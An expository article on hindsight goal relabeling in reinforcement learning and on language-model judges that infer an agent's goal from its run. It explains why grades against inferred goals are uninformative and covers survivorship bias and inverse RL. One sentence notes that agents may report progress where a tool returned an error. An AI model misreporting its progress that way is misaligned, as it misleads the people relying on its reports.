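# Hindsight goal relabeling and judges that infer an agent's task from its trajectory

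## What it means to choose an agent's goal after it has acted

Hindsight goal relabeling is a technique for training agents, which are programs or robots that act step by step to reach a goal. When an attempt misses its goal, the technique replaces that goal in the record with one the attempt did reach, and stores the result as a success. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, and its standard form there is Hindsight Experience Replay, a method from 2017. Researchers have since applied the idea to agents built on language models, where a second model reads the finished attempt and writes a goal for it in words. Some language models now do a related job as judges, inferring an agent's goal from its actions and scoring the attempt against that goal.

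Both procedures set the goal after the agent has acted. Normally, someone sets a task, the agent tries it, and a check against the task shows whether the agent succeeded. Setting the goal afterwards changes what a score means, and how much this matters depends on how the score is used.

### Agents, runs and rewards

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, describes an agent and an environment that interact in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, while an observation may leave things out. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory, or run, is in theory the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, but agents seldom have access to the full state, so in practice the record contains observations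 and actions.

The loop is the same for an agent built on a language model, although its parts look different. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that pursues goals in a complex environment, planning and acting with little help from people. A language-model agent's actions are mostly calls to tools, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and its observations are whatever the tools return. A run may take a handful of calls or thousands. The paper divides the log of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The task instruction is a separate item among the inputs, along with the list of tools and any standing instructions to the model, so it can be missing when the rest of the log survives.

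A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. Many tasks have only a sparse reward, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) defines as one for entering a small set of goal states and zero for everything else. Every unsuccessful run then totals zero, whether a robot hand stops a centimetre short of its target or never moves, so the reward gives the agent no guidance until it first succeeds.

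A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an input alongside the state, so one policy can pursue many different goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls acting towards a particular goal "commanding" that goal. The reward also depends on the goal, but the environment's response to an action does not. For example, a door opens or stays shut regardless of why the agent pushed it. The recorded steps therefore remain accurate under any goal, and relabeling them only requires recomputing the reward. The paper gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist. The walk is a successful example of going to the dentist, an unsuccessful but useful example for the gym if it crosses a road known to lead there, and a negative example for the office.

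### The commanded, achieved and inferred goal

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example of how the goals of a single run can differ. The agent works in ALFWorld, a text simulation of rooms and furniture, and is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It goes to the microwave, which is closed. Later it takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts it in the fridge, but it doesn't complete the task.

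The commanded goal is the one the agent received before it acted, here a cooled cup in a cabinet. An achieved goal is any goal that the run satisfied, whether or not anyone asked for it. In this run, "put a mug in the fridge" and "take a mug from the coffee machine" are both achieved goals. A run can have many achieved goals. In one frame of the game that Matthews and colleagues use, the agent has a stone pickaxe, carries five pieces of wood and has a furnace to its right, and all three are on the game's list of goals.

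The inferred goal is the one that a reader of the run assigns afterwards. In the mug case, the reader is a language model, which returns "put a mug in a fridge", a goal that the agent did achieve. Sometimes the model returns a goal that the agent didn't achieve. For another run it inferred "put a cool tomato in fridge", but the agent had only used the fridge to cool the tomato and had never put it inside. Li and colleagues checked 200 such labels by hand and found 180 of them correct.

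A judge can look for either what a run accomplished or what the agent was trying to accomplish. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for what was accomplished. Its agents operate real applications such as GitHub and Notion, and a language model then names the task of each run from the tool calls and responses alone. *AgentBrew* deletes the agent's written reasoning first, because the agent wrote it with the original instruction in view and may have reported progress where the tool returned an error. A judge looking for the agent's purpose would presumably keep that reasoning. In the run with the mug, a judge asked what the agent accomplished would name the fridge, but one asked about its purpose might well name the cabinet if the agent had mentioned it.

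### Why people choose the goal afterwards

The main reason to relabel failed runs is that they are plentiful and cost money to produce. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, estimates that standard training pipelines for language-model agents discard 60–75% of the data they collect because the runs failed. Much of the discarded data is competent work that did not meet the assigned goal. In Ding's example, an agent searches seven suppliers and identifies one just above a price cap. The agent fails the task, but its comparison of suppliers is complete and correct, and worth imitating under a different instruction. Ding reports that relabeling 3,000 similar runs took about 26 minutes and cost $2.98, far less per example than collecting new ones.

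The waste is worse with physical robots, because every attempt takes time on real hardware. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is told to put the green container in the bowl but puts the tape in the bowl instead. Xu and colleagues train the robot by comparing attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores zero. On a simulated microwave-closing task, where the robot never succeeded at first, the ordinary method discarded nearly all groups, while relabeling let them keep almost 80%. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 0% to 56% with relabeling and to 22% without it, after 160 attempts with each method.

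Agents can also learn from expert demonstrations, but Li and colleagues point out that these are costly to collect and often lack variety. On the household tasks, agents trained on relabeled runs and about a quarter of the demonstrations beat agents trained on the full set.

People also infer goals because many records carry no usable task description. Lyu and colleagues note that real applications come with neither a list of tasks nor a program that checks whether an agent has completed one. Similarly, in the driving logs that researchers use to train autonomous cars, a camera and a position sensor record that a car turned left, but not what a passenger had asked for. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, observe that most datasets pairing language with driving add the words after the drive. The person who writes such a label has seen how the manoeuvre ended,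 unlike a passenger giving directions, and this difference affects what the labels can be used for.

### Training data and grades

A goal chosen after an agent has acted can be used to make training data or to grade the agent. The same label may be sound for training but uninformative for grading.

As training data, a relabeled run is a demonstration. It pairs a goal with actions that reached it, and if the run really did reach the goal, the pair is correct wherever the goal came from. (The actions may still be a roundabout way of getting there.) Martinez-Sanchez and Greer put the underlying point in terms of probability. Let A be the recorded action, S the situation just before it, and L′ a label that someone writes after the drive. Swapping one label for another cannot alter a drive that is already over, so

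P(A | do(L′ = ℓ), S) = P(A | S),

where "do" means that someone sets the label to ℓ by hand instead of reading it off the action. The label still carries information about the action, because its writer saw the action, and a model can learn from the association. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer accordingly call such training "not inherently invalid". They treat it as an open empirical question whether a model trained this way follows a new instruction when other cues point elsewhere.

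Even in training, relabeling discards information about the original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sets out from point A for point B and ends up at point C. The agent could learn from this run that its actions lead to C and that they are a poor way to reach B. Plain relabeling keeps only the first lesson, so an agent that tends to wander collects apparent successes and may reinforce the habit. Zhang and colleagues therefore evaluate each run against both the relabeled goal and the original one.

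A grade is supposed to tell people whether an agent does what they ask, or at least whether it can, so it must be possible for the run to miss the goal. Kirgis and colleagues require a valid capability evaluation to have "a clearly specified target" and necessary and sufficient conditions for success. A target copied from the result fails that requirement. The problem is easy to see in Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, which documents a widely used set of simulated robots. The software stores the desired goal and the achieved goal as separate entries, and the reward function compares the two. To relabel a run, the sample code replaces the desired goal with the achieved one and calls the same function again, which then compares the achieved goal with itself. This is a sensible step in producing training data, but it would be worthless as a grade because the two entries match wherever the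 robot arm is.

Scores against inferred goals are also hard to compare. Xu and colleagues argue that rewards would be incomparable if each attempt had its own instruction, so their training method chooses one new instruction for a whole group of attempts and scores every attempt against it. The same problem presumably arises when evaluating two agents. If a judge infers an easy goal from one agent's run and a hard goal from the other's, equal scores do not indicate equal ability.

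A relabeled goal can become a real test if the agent is given that goal and run again. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new task for which a failed run would have been a valid solution, then runs the agent again on that task. This turned roughly half of the failing runs into passing ones. Counting the original runs as successes at their new tasks would have produced a much higher figure, since the model wrote the tasks to fit them. The rerun figure is a better measure of the agent because the agent could fail the second attempt.

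The people who relabel runs for training seem well aware of the difference, because they do not grade their agents against goals chosen afterward. Lyu and colleagues infer tasks to train on, but measure the result with the checking programs of two existing benchmarks, which they use only for evaluation. Ding reports success on tasks held out from training. Li and colleagues count an ALFWorld run as a success only if it meets every condition of the instructed goal, so the run that ends with the mug in the fridge would count as a failure in their results, even though they train on it as a demonstration.

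A close match to recorded driving can be weak evidence that a model follows instructions. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer trained four driving models on spoken directions from a navigation app. The models' errors in predicting the car's path fell by 23–59% on separate drives where a passenger gave the directions, yet the instructions had an inconsistent effect on the predictions. A model can do well at this task by extrapolating the car's recent motion. To test whether the models followed instructions, the researchers had to freeze the scene at an intersection, request a legal turn that the driver had not taken, and check whether the predicted path changed to match. A label inferred from the original drive could not have provided this test.

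### A map with two branches

A small example shows the difficulty precisely. An agent starts in a state where it can go left or right. Left leads to a room from which it can reach only one end state, A. Right leads to a hall from which it can reach three, B, C and D. Each action always has the same result, and a run stops when the agent reaches an end state. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the goal.

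| First move | Leads to | End states within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Room | A |
| Right | Hall | B, C, D |

Suppose someone commands an agent to reach A, and it goes right and stops at C. The commanded goal is A and the achieved goal is C. A judge that knows the command records a failure, but a judge that sees only the run and assumes the agent meant to stop where it did infers C and records a success. The second judge would give the same verdict to an agent that took the same steps after being told to reach C, even though only that agent did as it was told. What can we learn about an agent from a high score, then, if the judge fits the goal to the behaviour?

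## How hindsight relabeling turns a failed run into a success

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) trains agents well, but it scores every run as a success at its relabeled goal, so we can't learn anything about the agent from that score alone.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces hindsight relabeling with the example of a hockey player who misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

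### Replaying a run with another goal

HER treats a goal g as a predicate, a test f_g(s) that equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. For a robot pushing a box, the test is whether the box is close enough to a target position. HER also needs a rule m that takes any state and returns a goal that the state satisfies, so f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s. For the box, m returns its current position. The reward for each step is 0 if the resulting state satisfies the goal and −1 otherwise.

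Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and run the policy with g as one of its inputs.
2. Compute the reward of each step against g. Store the step in a replay buffer, a large memory of past steps, as a transition: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the goal.
3. Choose one or more other goals that the run reached. The "final" strategy takes the goal satisfied by the last state. The "future" strategy takes k random states from later in the same run.
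4. Recompute the reward of the same step against each new goal, and store the step again with that goal in place of g.
5. Draw a random batch of transitions from the buffer and update the policy.

The update uses a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s while pursuing g. For a stored transition with reward r and next state s′, the update moves Q(s, a, g) towards

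r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns to prefer actions with high Q-values for the goal it receives. Once the goal becomes the place where the box stopped, the last step earns 0 instead of −1, and repeated updates carry that value back to the steps that led there.

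Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight relabeling on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a random pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent will practically never hit the right one by chance. A standard Q-learning method solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

### The robot-arm experiments

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a box to a target on a table, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. A run counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the commanded target, or 20 cm for sliding. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds.

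The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabeling and none without it. Without relabeling, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress, but only on sliding. The "future" strategy worked best with k at 4 or 8, and larger values did worse because the buffer held too few steps with their original goals. Rewards based on the distance to the target failed on every task, with or without relabeling, and the arm sometimes learned not to touch the box at all. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

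To help with lifting, half of the training runs began from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) did not use this starting state, and its HER baseline always failed at lifting. This is expected because relabeling can only use goals that some run has reached, and no run reaches a goal in the air if the box never leaves the table.

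### Success by construction

Suppose someone commands an agent to reach B on the two-branch map, and two runs miss it. A run scores 1 if it ended at the goal and 0 if it did not.

| Run | Score for commanded goal B | Relabeled goal | Score for relabeled goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 0 | A | 1 |
| Right, then C | 0 | C | 1 |

The run that went right was a better attempt at B, because it kept B within reach, while going left ruled B out. After relabeling, both runs score 1. Any other run would too, because m always returns a goal that the final state satisfies. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *GCHR* that relabeled transitions have positive rewards "by construction". An expert and an agent that moves at random would therefore both have a success rate of 100%.

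The same thing happens outside robotics. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a language model's wrong derivation with the answer it actually reaches. Kirtania and colleagues built a system that draws written lessons from runs. The same pattern of behaviour yields a warning about what went wrong if it is labelled "failing", and advice on what to do if it is labelled "passing".

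### Why training tolerates this

These automatic successes don't undermine training because the policy takes the goal as an input. The run that moved right and stopped at C raises the value of those moves when the goal is C. It does not teach the agent that reaching C counts as success when the goal is B. A neural network may generalize some of what it learns to similar goals, which is usually what its designers want. HER also keeps the original transition, so the buffer still records that this run earned no reward for B. Once other runs have stopped at B, the buffer also contains a route there, which the agent can follow when the goal is B.

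Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the arm on commanded goals, so relabeled successes could not inflate the reported results. Relabeling helped even when every run had the same commanded goal. Presumably, learning to move a box to other places teaches an agent much of what it needs to move the box to the commanded one.

### Where luck misleads

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, where the state and action determine the next state, provided the agent can reach every goal from any starting state. "Unbiased" means that HER's updates point, on average, in the same direction as correct Q-learning updates, so the true Q-values are a stable solution.

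The proof does not extend to environments with randomness. Suppose an agent tries to reach a target 1,000 times by a gamble and 1,000 times by a careful method.

| Method | Attempts | Reached the target | True success rate | Success rate in runs relabeled with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Careful | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 100% |

The 900 failed gambles are still in the data, relabeled as successes at reaching wherever they ended. The runs relabeled with the target include only the attempts that reached it, so the two methods look equally reliable. If the gamble is also quicker, it looks better than the other method, because every step before the goal gives a reward of −1.

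HER reduces the error by keeping the original goals. Suppose all 2,000 attempts aimed at the target, and the buffer holds each one twice, once with its commanded goal and once with the goal it reached. Among the entries for the target, gambles then succeed in 200 of 1,100 (18%) and careful attempts in 1,200 of 1,600 (75%). Both rates are too high, but the careful method still has the higher rate. With four relabeled copies of each attempt, the rates rise to 36% and 88%.

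Blier and Ollivier construct a case in which the error decides the outcome. They take any environment with finitely many states and goals and add one action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, in every state where the agent can still move. In their experiment, the HER agent learned to freeze itself every time, while an agent trained with ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning, without relabeling, learned to reach its goals.

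Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) called the problem "survivorship bias" in *USHER* and found it in more realistic settings. In a simulated driving task, the agent trained with HER ran a red light. On a small map, it took a short path across a square with a 75% chance of stopping the robot, although a longer path was safe and had a higher expected reward.

Their correction gives each stored step a weight that cancels the distortion. In the gamble example, every gamble relabeled with the target reached it, but only 10% of all gambles do. Successful gambles therefore appear ten times too often and get a weight of 0.1. The careful method gets a weight of 0.6, and together these weights restore the true rates. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the weights, and the method mixes in some randomly drawn goals to avoid dividing by zero.

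The correction raised success from 55% to 75% for a simulated robot that throws a ball in occasional wind. It matched HER on deterministic arm tasks but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. On a physical robot, it reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4 of 10, but there were too few trials to conclude much.

Blier and Ollivier propose a different remedy, an algorithm called δ-DQN. It raises the value of whichever goal the current state satisfies, and uses a goal drawn independently of the run for the rest of the update. This removes the bias but makes learning noisier, and δ-DQN failed at a robotic pushing task that HER could learn. An unbiased method is therefore not always better, especially where actions have predictable results.

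Matthews and colleagues avoid selecting goals altogether by updating every transition against every goal on a list, including the goals that the run missed. This should remove the bias from luck, because a goal's inclusion no longer depends on whether the run happened to reach it. Their network handled 512 goals with a 34% slowdown compared with learning from one goal at a time, but the approach needs a finite list of goals. They say HER is still the "ubiquitous" relabeling method for tasks with a yes-or-no reward at the end.

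### Where imitation misleads

Some methods train the agent to copy its relabeled runs instead of using Q-values. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). It treats every run as a successful demonstration of how to reach the state where the run ended, or any state along the way. If the agent took action a_t in state s_t and was in state s_t+h after h more steps, GCSL stores a_t as the right action for reaching s_t+h in h steps. A run of 50 steps gives 1,225 such examples. The policy learns to predict the stored action from the state, the goal and the number of steps left. It then collects new runs, which GCSL relabels too.

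Let J(π) be the probability that policy π ends its run at the commanded goal, and J_GCSL(π) its score at predicting the stored actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C,

where T is the length of a run, α is the largest difference between π and the policy that collected the data, and C does not depend on π. Better imitation therefore raises a floor under the agent's performance, although performance itself need not rise with the floor. For deterministic environments they prove something stronger: if the data cover every action, the policy that imitates best also reaches commanded goals most often. This counts only where a run ends, so a roundabout route is as good as a direct one.

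This guarantee can also fail when the environment is random. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proved that a family of methods including GCSL does not converge to the best policy in a wide class of random environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio, 2025) later showed that the learned policies and their values change continuously as randomness is added to a deterministic environment, so a very small amount should do little harm.

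*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses Connect Four as an example. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can win by playing well throughout, or by stacking four pieces on the right and hoping the opponent doesn't block them. An agent that copies wins treats both kinds of win the same.

In the gamble example, copying relabeled runs can halve an agent's success rate. With 1,000 attempts of each kind, the runs relabeled with the target consist of 100 gambles and 600 careful attempts, so an agent that copies them gambles one time in seven. But the mix also depends on what the agent does when pursuing other goals. Suppose it always takes care when commanded to reach the target, and gambles when commanded to reach any other goal. It makes 1,000 careful attempts at the target, of which 600 succeed, and 9,000 gambles at other goals,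 of which 900 reach the target by luck. The relabeled runs now contain 900 gambles and 600 careful attempts. After copying them, the agent gambles 60% of the time when commanded to reach the target, and its success rate falls from 60% to 30%.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain this by splitting imitation into two steps. Let β(a | s, e) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when pursuing task e. Imitation first averages this behaviour over all the tasks that the agent was pursuing, which gives β(a | s). It then favours the actions that tend to achieve task e:

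π(a | s, e) ∝ Q(s, a, e) β(a | s).

In the example, the agent gambles 90% of the time on average and reaches the target 15% of the time. Gambling succeeds 10% of the time and the alternative 60%, so reweighting the two by these rates doubles the overall success rate to 30%. That is still much lower than the success rate the agent already had when commanded to reach the target.

Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with two tasks in which imitation lowers the agent's returns by about 13%, and prove that repeating the procedure can make the policy worse with each repetition. More data or a larger network would not help, because the averaging is part of the method. They also tested a grid with two goals, commanding one nine times as often as the other. The policy trained by imitation never learned a good route to the rarer goal.

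Their correction is to train a second policy, π_N(a | s), on the average behaviour, and use it to undo the averaging:

new policy ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s).

In the gamble example, the ratio restores the true one-to-six odds between the two methods. The agent never gambled when commanded to reach the target, so it stays careful.

The correction brought a median improvement of only 3% on the tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used. The improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original tasks were accidentally easy because their data were nearly uniform. Imitation can therefore be far from optimal, and how far depends on how uneven the data are. People who care about only one goal can avoid the averaging by commanding only that goal while collecting data.

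Eysenbach and colleagues also questioned whether every run should count as a success at some task. In a small test, they labeled some states as failures at every task, which in effect discarded the runs that reached nothing better than those states. This helped when they had plenty of data but hurt when they had little.

To get negative feedback from the original goal, Zhang and colleagues train a network to estimate how close two states are in the agent's experience. If a run ends far from its commanded goal, the method lowers its estimate of how likely the run's actions are to lead to that goal. This can penalize correct moves along with mistakes. If an agent commanded to reach B went right and then stopped at C, both moves would get negative feedback, though only the second was a mistake. The method also requires a record of the commanded goal.

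## How a goal is inferred from behaviour, and why some goal always fits

HER can choose a new goal automatically because every state satisfies some goal. This doesn't work for every task. If a robot must run at a certain speed while saving energy, its final position doesn't show which balance of speed and energy the run suits best. A more general approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which means finding the task for which the observed behaviour would be optimal, or nearly so. The inferred task depends on how skilled we assume the agent is, because any behaviour fits any goal if we assume the agent is bad enough at pursuing it.

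### From a run to a task

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary training. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that hindsight relabeling is a case of the same problem. They use the "maximum-entropy" version, which assumes that an agent favours runs with high reward but acts with some randomness. Let ψ be a task, τ a run, and R_ψ(τ) the total reward that the run earns on the task. An agent pursuing ψ then produces τ with probability

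p(τ | ψ) = d(τ) exp(R_ψ(τ)) / Z(ψ).

Here d(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the action before it. It is the environment's contribution and is the same for every task. Z(ψ) is the partition function, the sum of d(τ) exp(R_ψ(τ)) over all possible runs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely.

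Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of a task given a run:

p(ψ | τ) = p(τ | ψ) p(ψ) / p(τ).

The prior, p(ψ), is the task's probability before anyone sees the run. Neither d(τ) nor p(τ) depends on the task, so both drop out of the comparison between tasks. This leaves the posterior over goals:

p(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ)).

A task is therefore probable if it was already common, or if the run earned a lot on it compared with log Z. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) describe Z as a notion of the average reward over all possible runs. A run that earns more than this average is evidence for the task.

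Eysenbach and colleagues prove that with labels drawn from this posterior, the data is at least as close to what an ideal agent would produce across all the tasks as it was with the original labels. This is because keeping the commanded goals is one way of labeling the runs, and the posterior is the best of all the ways. But the guarantee is about training data, and it doesn't mean that the inferred goal is the one the agent was pursuing. The method will discard a correct record of the command if another task fits the run better.

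### Relabeling with the final state

We can recover HER's "final" strategy with a reward of 0 at every step, except that the last step earns minus infinity if the run ends anywhere other than the goal. Since exp(−∞) is 0, every goal except the final state gets a posterior probability of 0, so the final state gets a probability of 1 as long as its prior was above zero, however small.

The infinite penalty assumes that an agent always reaches its goal. In this model, an agent that wants B always ends at B, so a run that ended at C cannot have been a failed attempt at B. Final-state relabeling therefore counts every run as a success. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this reward is rarely the measure of success that people care about.

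### Correcting for easy tasks

For other rewards, the partition function can change the answer. Suppose that only two runs are possible and that the environment treats them alike, so we can leave out d(τ). Run 1 earns 10 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, while run 2 earns 9 and 4. Then

log Z(task 1) = log(e¹⁰ + e⁹) ≈ 10.31

log Z(task 2) = log(e¹ + e⁴) ≈ 4.05.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of run 1 | 10 | 1 |
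| Reward of run 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Run 1, reward minus log Z | −0.31 | −3.05 |
| Run 2, reward minus log Z | −1.31 | −0.05 |

If we assign each run to the task with the highest reward, both runs go to task 1. If we first subtract log Z from the rewards, run 2 goes to task 2. Task 1 gives a high reward whatever the agent does, so run 2's reward of 9 on it is unremarkable. An agent pursuing task 1 would produce run 2 only 27% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent pursuing task 2. If the two tasks are equally common, the posterior probability is 94% that run 1 was an attempt at task 1, and 78% that run 2 was an attempt at task 2.

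Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot by adding a constant to the reward for one of its target speeds. The full method was unaffected, because the constant raises the reward and log Z by the same amount and so cancels out. When they left out Z, the method assigned a disproportionate share of the runs to that speed, and the agent that learned from those labels did badly.

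By contrast, if we double all the rewards for task 1, the model predicts that an agent pursuing that task will choose the better run more reliably. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of models of how people travel, notes that rescaling a reward can be indistinguishable from changing the amount of noise in the agent's choices. The size of the rewards is therefore partly an assumption about how skilled the agent is.

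Z is also hard to calculate because it covers every possible run. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it from a batch of stored experience. Wantlin and colleagues instead train a network to infer the goal directly from the run. They also prove that an existing method for imitating a single demonstration systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy because it ignores Z.

### How closely relabeling recovers the true task

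Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether relabeling methods could recover the task that an agent had really been pursuing. They compared three ways of choosing among candidate tasks:

- Reward relabeling chooses the task on which the run earned the most.
- Approximate inverse reinforcement learning ranks the run against earlier runs on each task, and chooses the task on which it ranks highest.
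- Advantage relabeling subtracts the reward that the current policy would expect to earn on each task, and chooses the task with the largest surplus.

Ranking and subtracting the expected reward both have roughly the same effect as log Z. In the example above, ranking would assign run 2 to task 2, because run 2 ranks above run 1 on that task and below it on task 1.

The test agent was a simulated point that had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its energy use. Li and colleagues trained it until its performance levelled off, then ran it on 1,000 random tasks. Each method chose a label for each run from 100 random candidates. The researchers then plotted how heavily the true task penalized energy use against how heavily the chosen task did.

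Ranking came fairly close to the true values, with some noise, although it compared each run with only 10 earlier ones. Advantage relabeling was slightly more precise but failed when the energy penalty was large, probably because its estimates of expected reward were too rough to separate those tasks. Reward relabeling did poorly. The results are scatter plots of one of the six task parameters, with no overall error rate, so it's hard to say exactly how accurate the better methods were.

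These methods have a bigger limitation when applied to failed runs. The agent had finished training, so its runs were presumably close to optimal for their true tasks, which is the easiest case for inverse reinforcement learning. On a failed run, the same methods would search for a task that the run happened to suit, as Li and colleagues designed them to do.

Faster learning is only weak evidence that the inferred goals are right. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments on six goal-reaching tasks, agents always learned at least as quickly with posterior relabeling as with the alternatives. But relabeling with random goals was also competitive, and on some tasks it beat relabeling with the final state.

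### Why some goal always fits

So far, the inference has relied on a set of possible tasks and a fixed model of how the agent acts. Without these, the problem has far too many solutions. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest is a constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal because every action earns the same. To narrow the choice, they preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

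The maximum-entropy posterior has its own protection against constant rewards. If the example included a task 3 that paid 10 for either run, that task would tie with task 1 on raw reward for run 1 and have the highest raw reward for run 2. But its log Z is 10.69, so both runs score −0.69 on it, which is lower than run 1 scores on task 1 and run 2 scores on task 2. A constant reward makes both runs equally likely, so it explains neither very well.

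Some ambiguity remains even in this model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to a "potential", roughly a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. Such bonuses change the reward at each step but not the agent's choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing behaviour for the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve this ambiguity. More data can therefore help, provided we know how the agent turns its goals into actions.

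If we don't know how an agent turns its goal into actions, more data may not help us infer the goal at all. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases. An observer who sees the policy π needs to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

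Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. On the two-branch map, an agent that goes right and stops at C might be a competent agent that wanted C, a clumsy agent that wanted B, or an agent that wanted to avoid C but reliably acts against its own goals. Even perfect knowledge of the agent's policy doesn't show which explanation is correct, because they all predict the same actions.

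The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any valid pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some useless pairs come very close to this limit:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner simply outputs π.
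- At every step, the agent wants to take exactly the action it takes, and its planner chooses whatever it wants most at that moment.

Reversing both the goal and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Describing an agent as good at pursuing R is therefore about as simple as describing it as equally bad at pursuing the opposite of R. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones.

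Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument on an online forum in 2018. For any policy, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to the action the policy takes after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The policy maximizes this function perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximizes its utility if we define that utility as twitching in precisely that way. Shah concluded that we cannot infer that a system has goals from the fact that its behaviour maximizes some utility function. By the same reasoning, the fact that a judge can find a goal that fits a run is not evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal.

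One reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, proposes attributing a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of its behaviour. This is a sensible way to exclude Shah's utility function, which just lists everything the policy does. "The agent is heading for C" can be much shorter than a list of the agent's moves. But a short description can still be wrong, as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agents show.

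### What makes the inference informative

Inferring a goal can still be informative, but the judge needs a restricted list of goals, a prior over them, and an estimate of the agent's competence that doesn't come from the run being judged. Suppose a run on the two-branch map ends at C, and the judge knows the goal was A, B, C or D. Let competence be the probability that the agent ends at its goal, and suppose its misses are spread equally over the other three end states. The table shows what the judge should conclude under different assumptions. In every case, A, C and D are equally likely beforehand.

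| Prior for B | Competence | Posterior for B | Posterior for C | Probability that the run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 70% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
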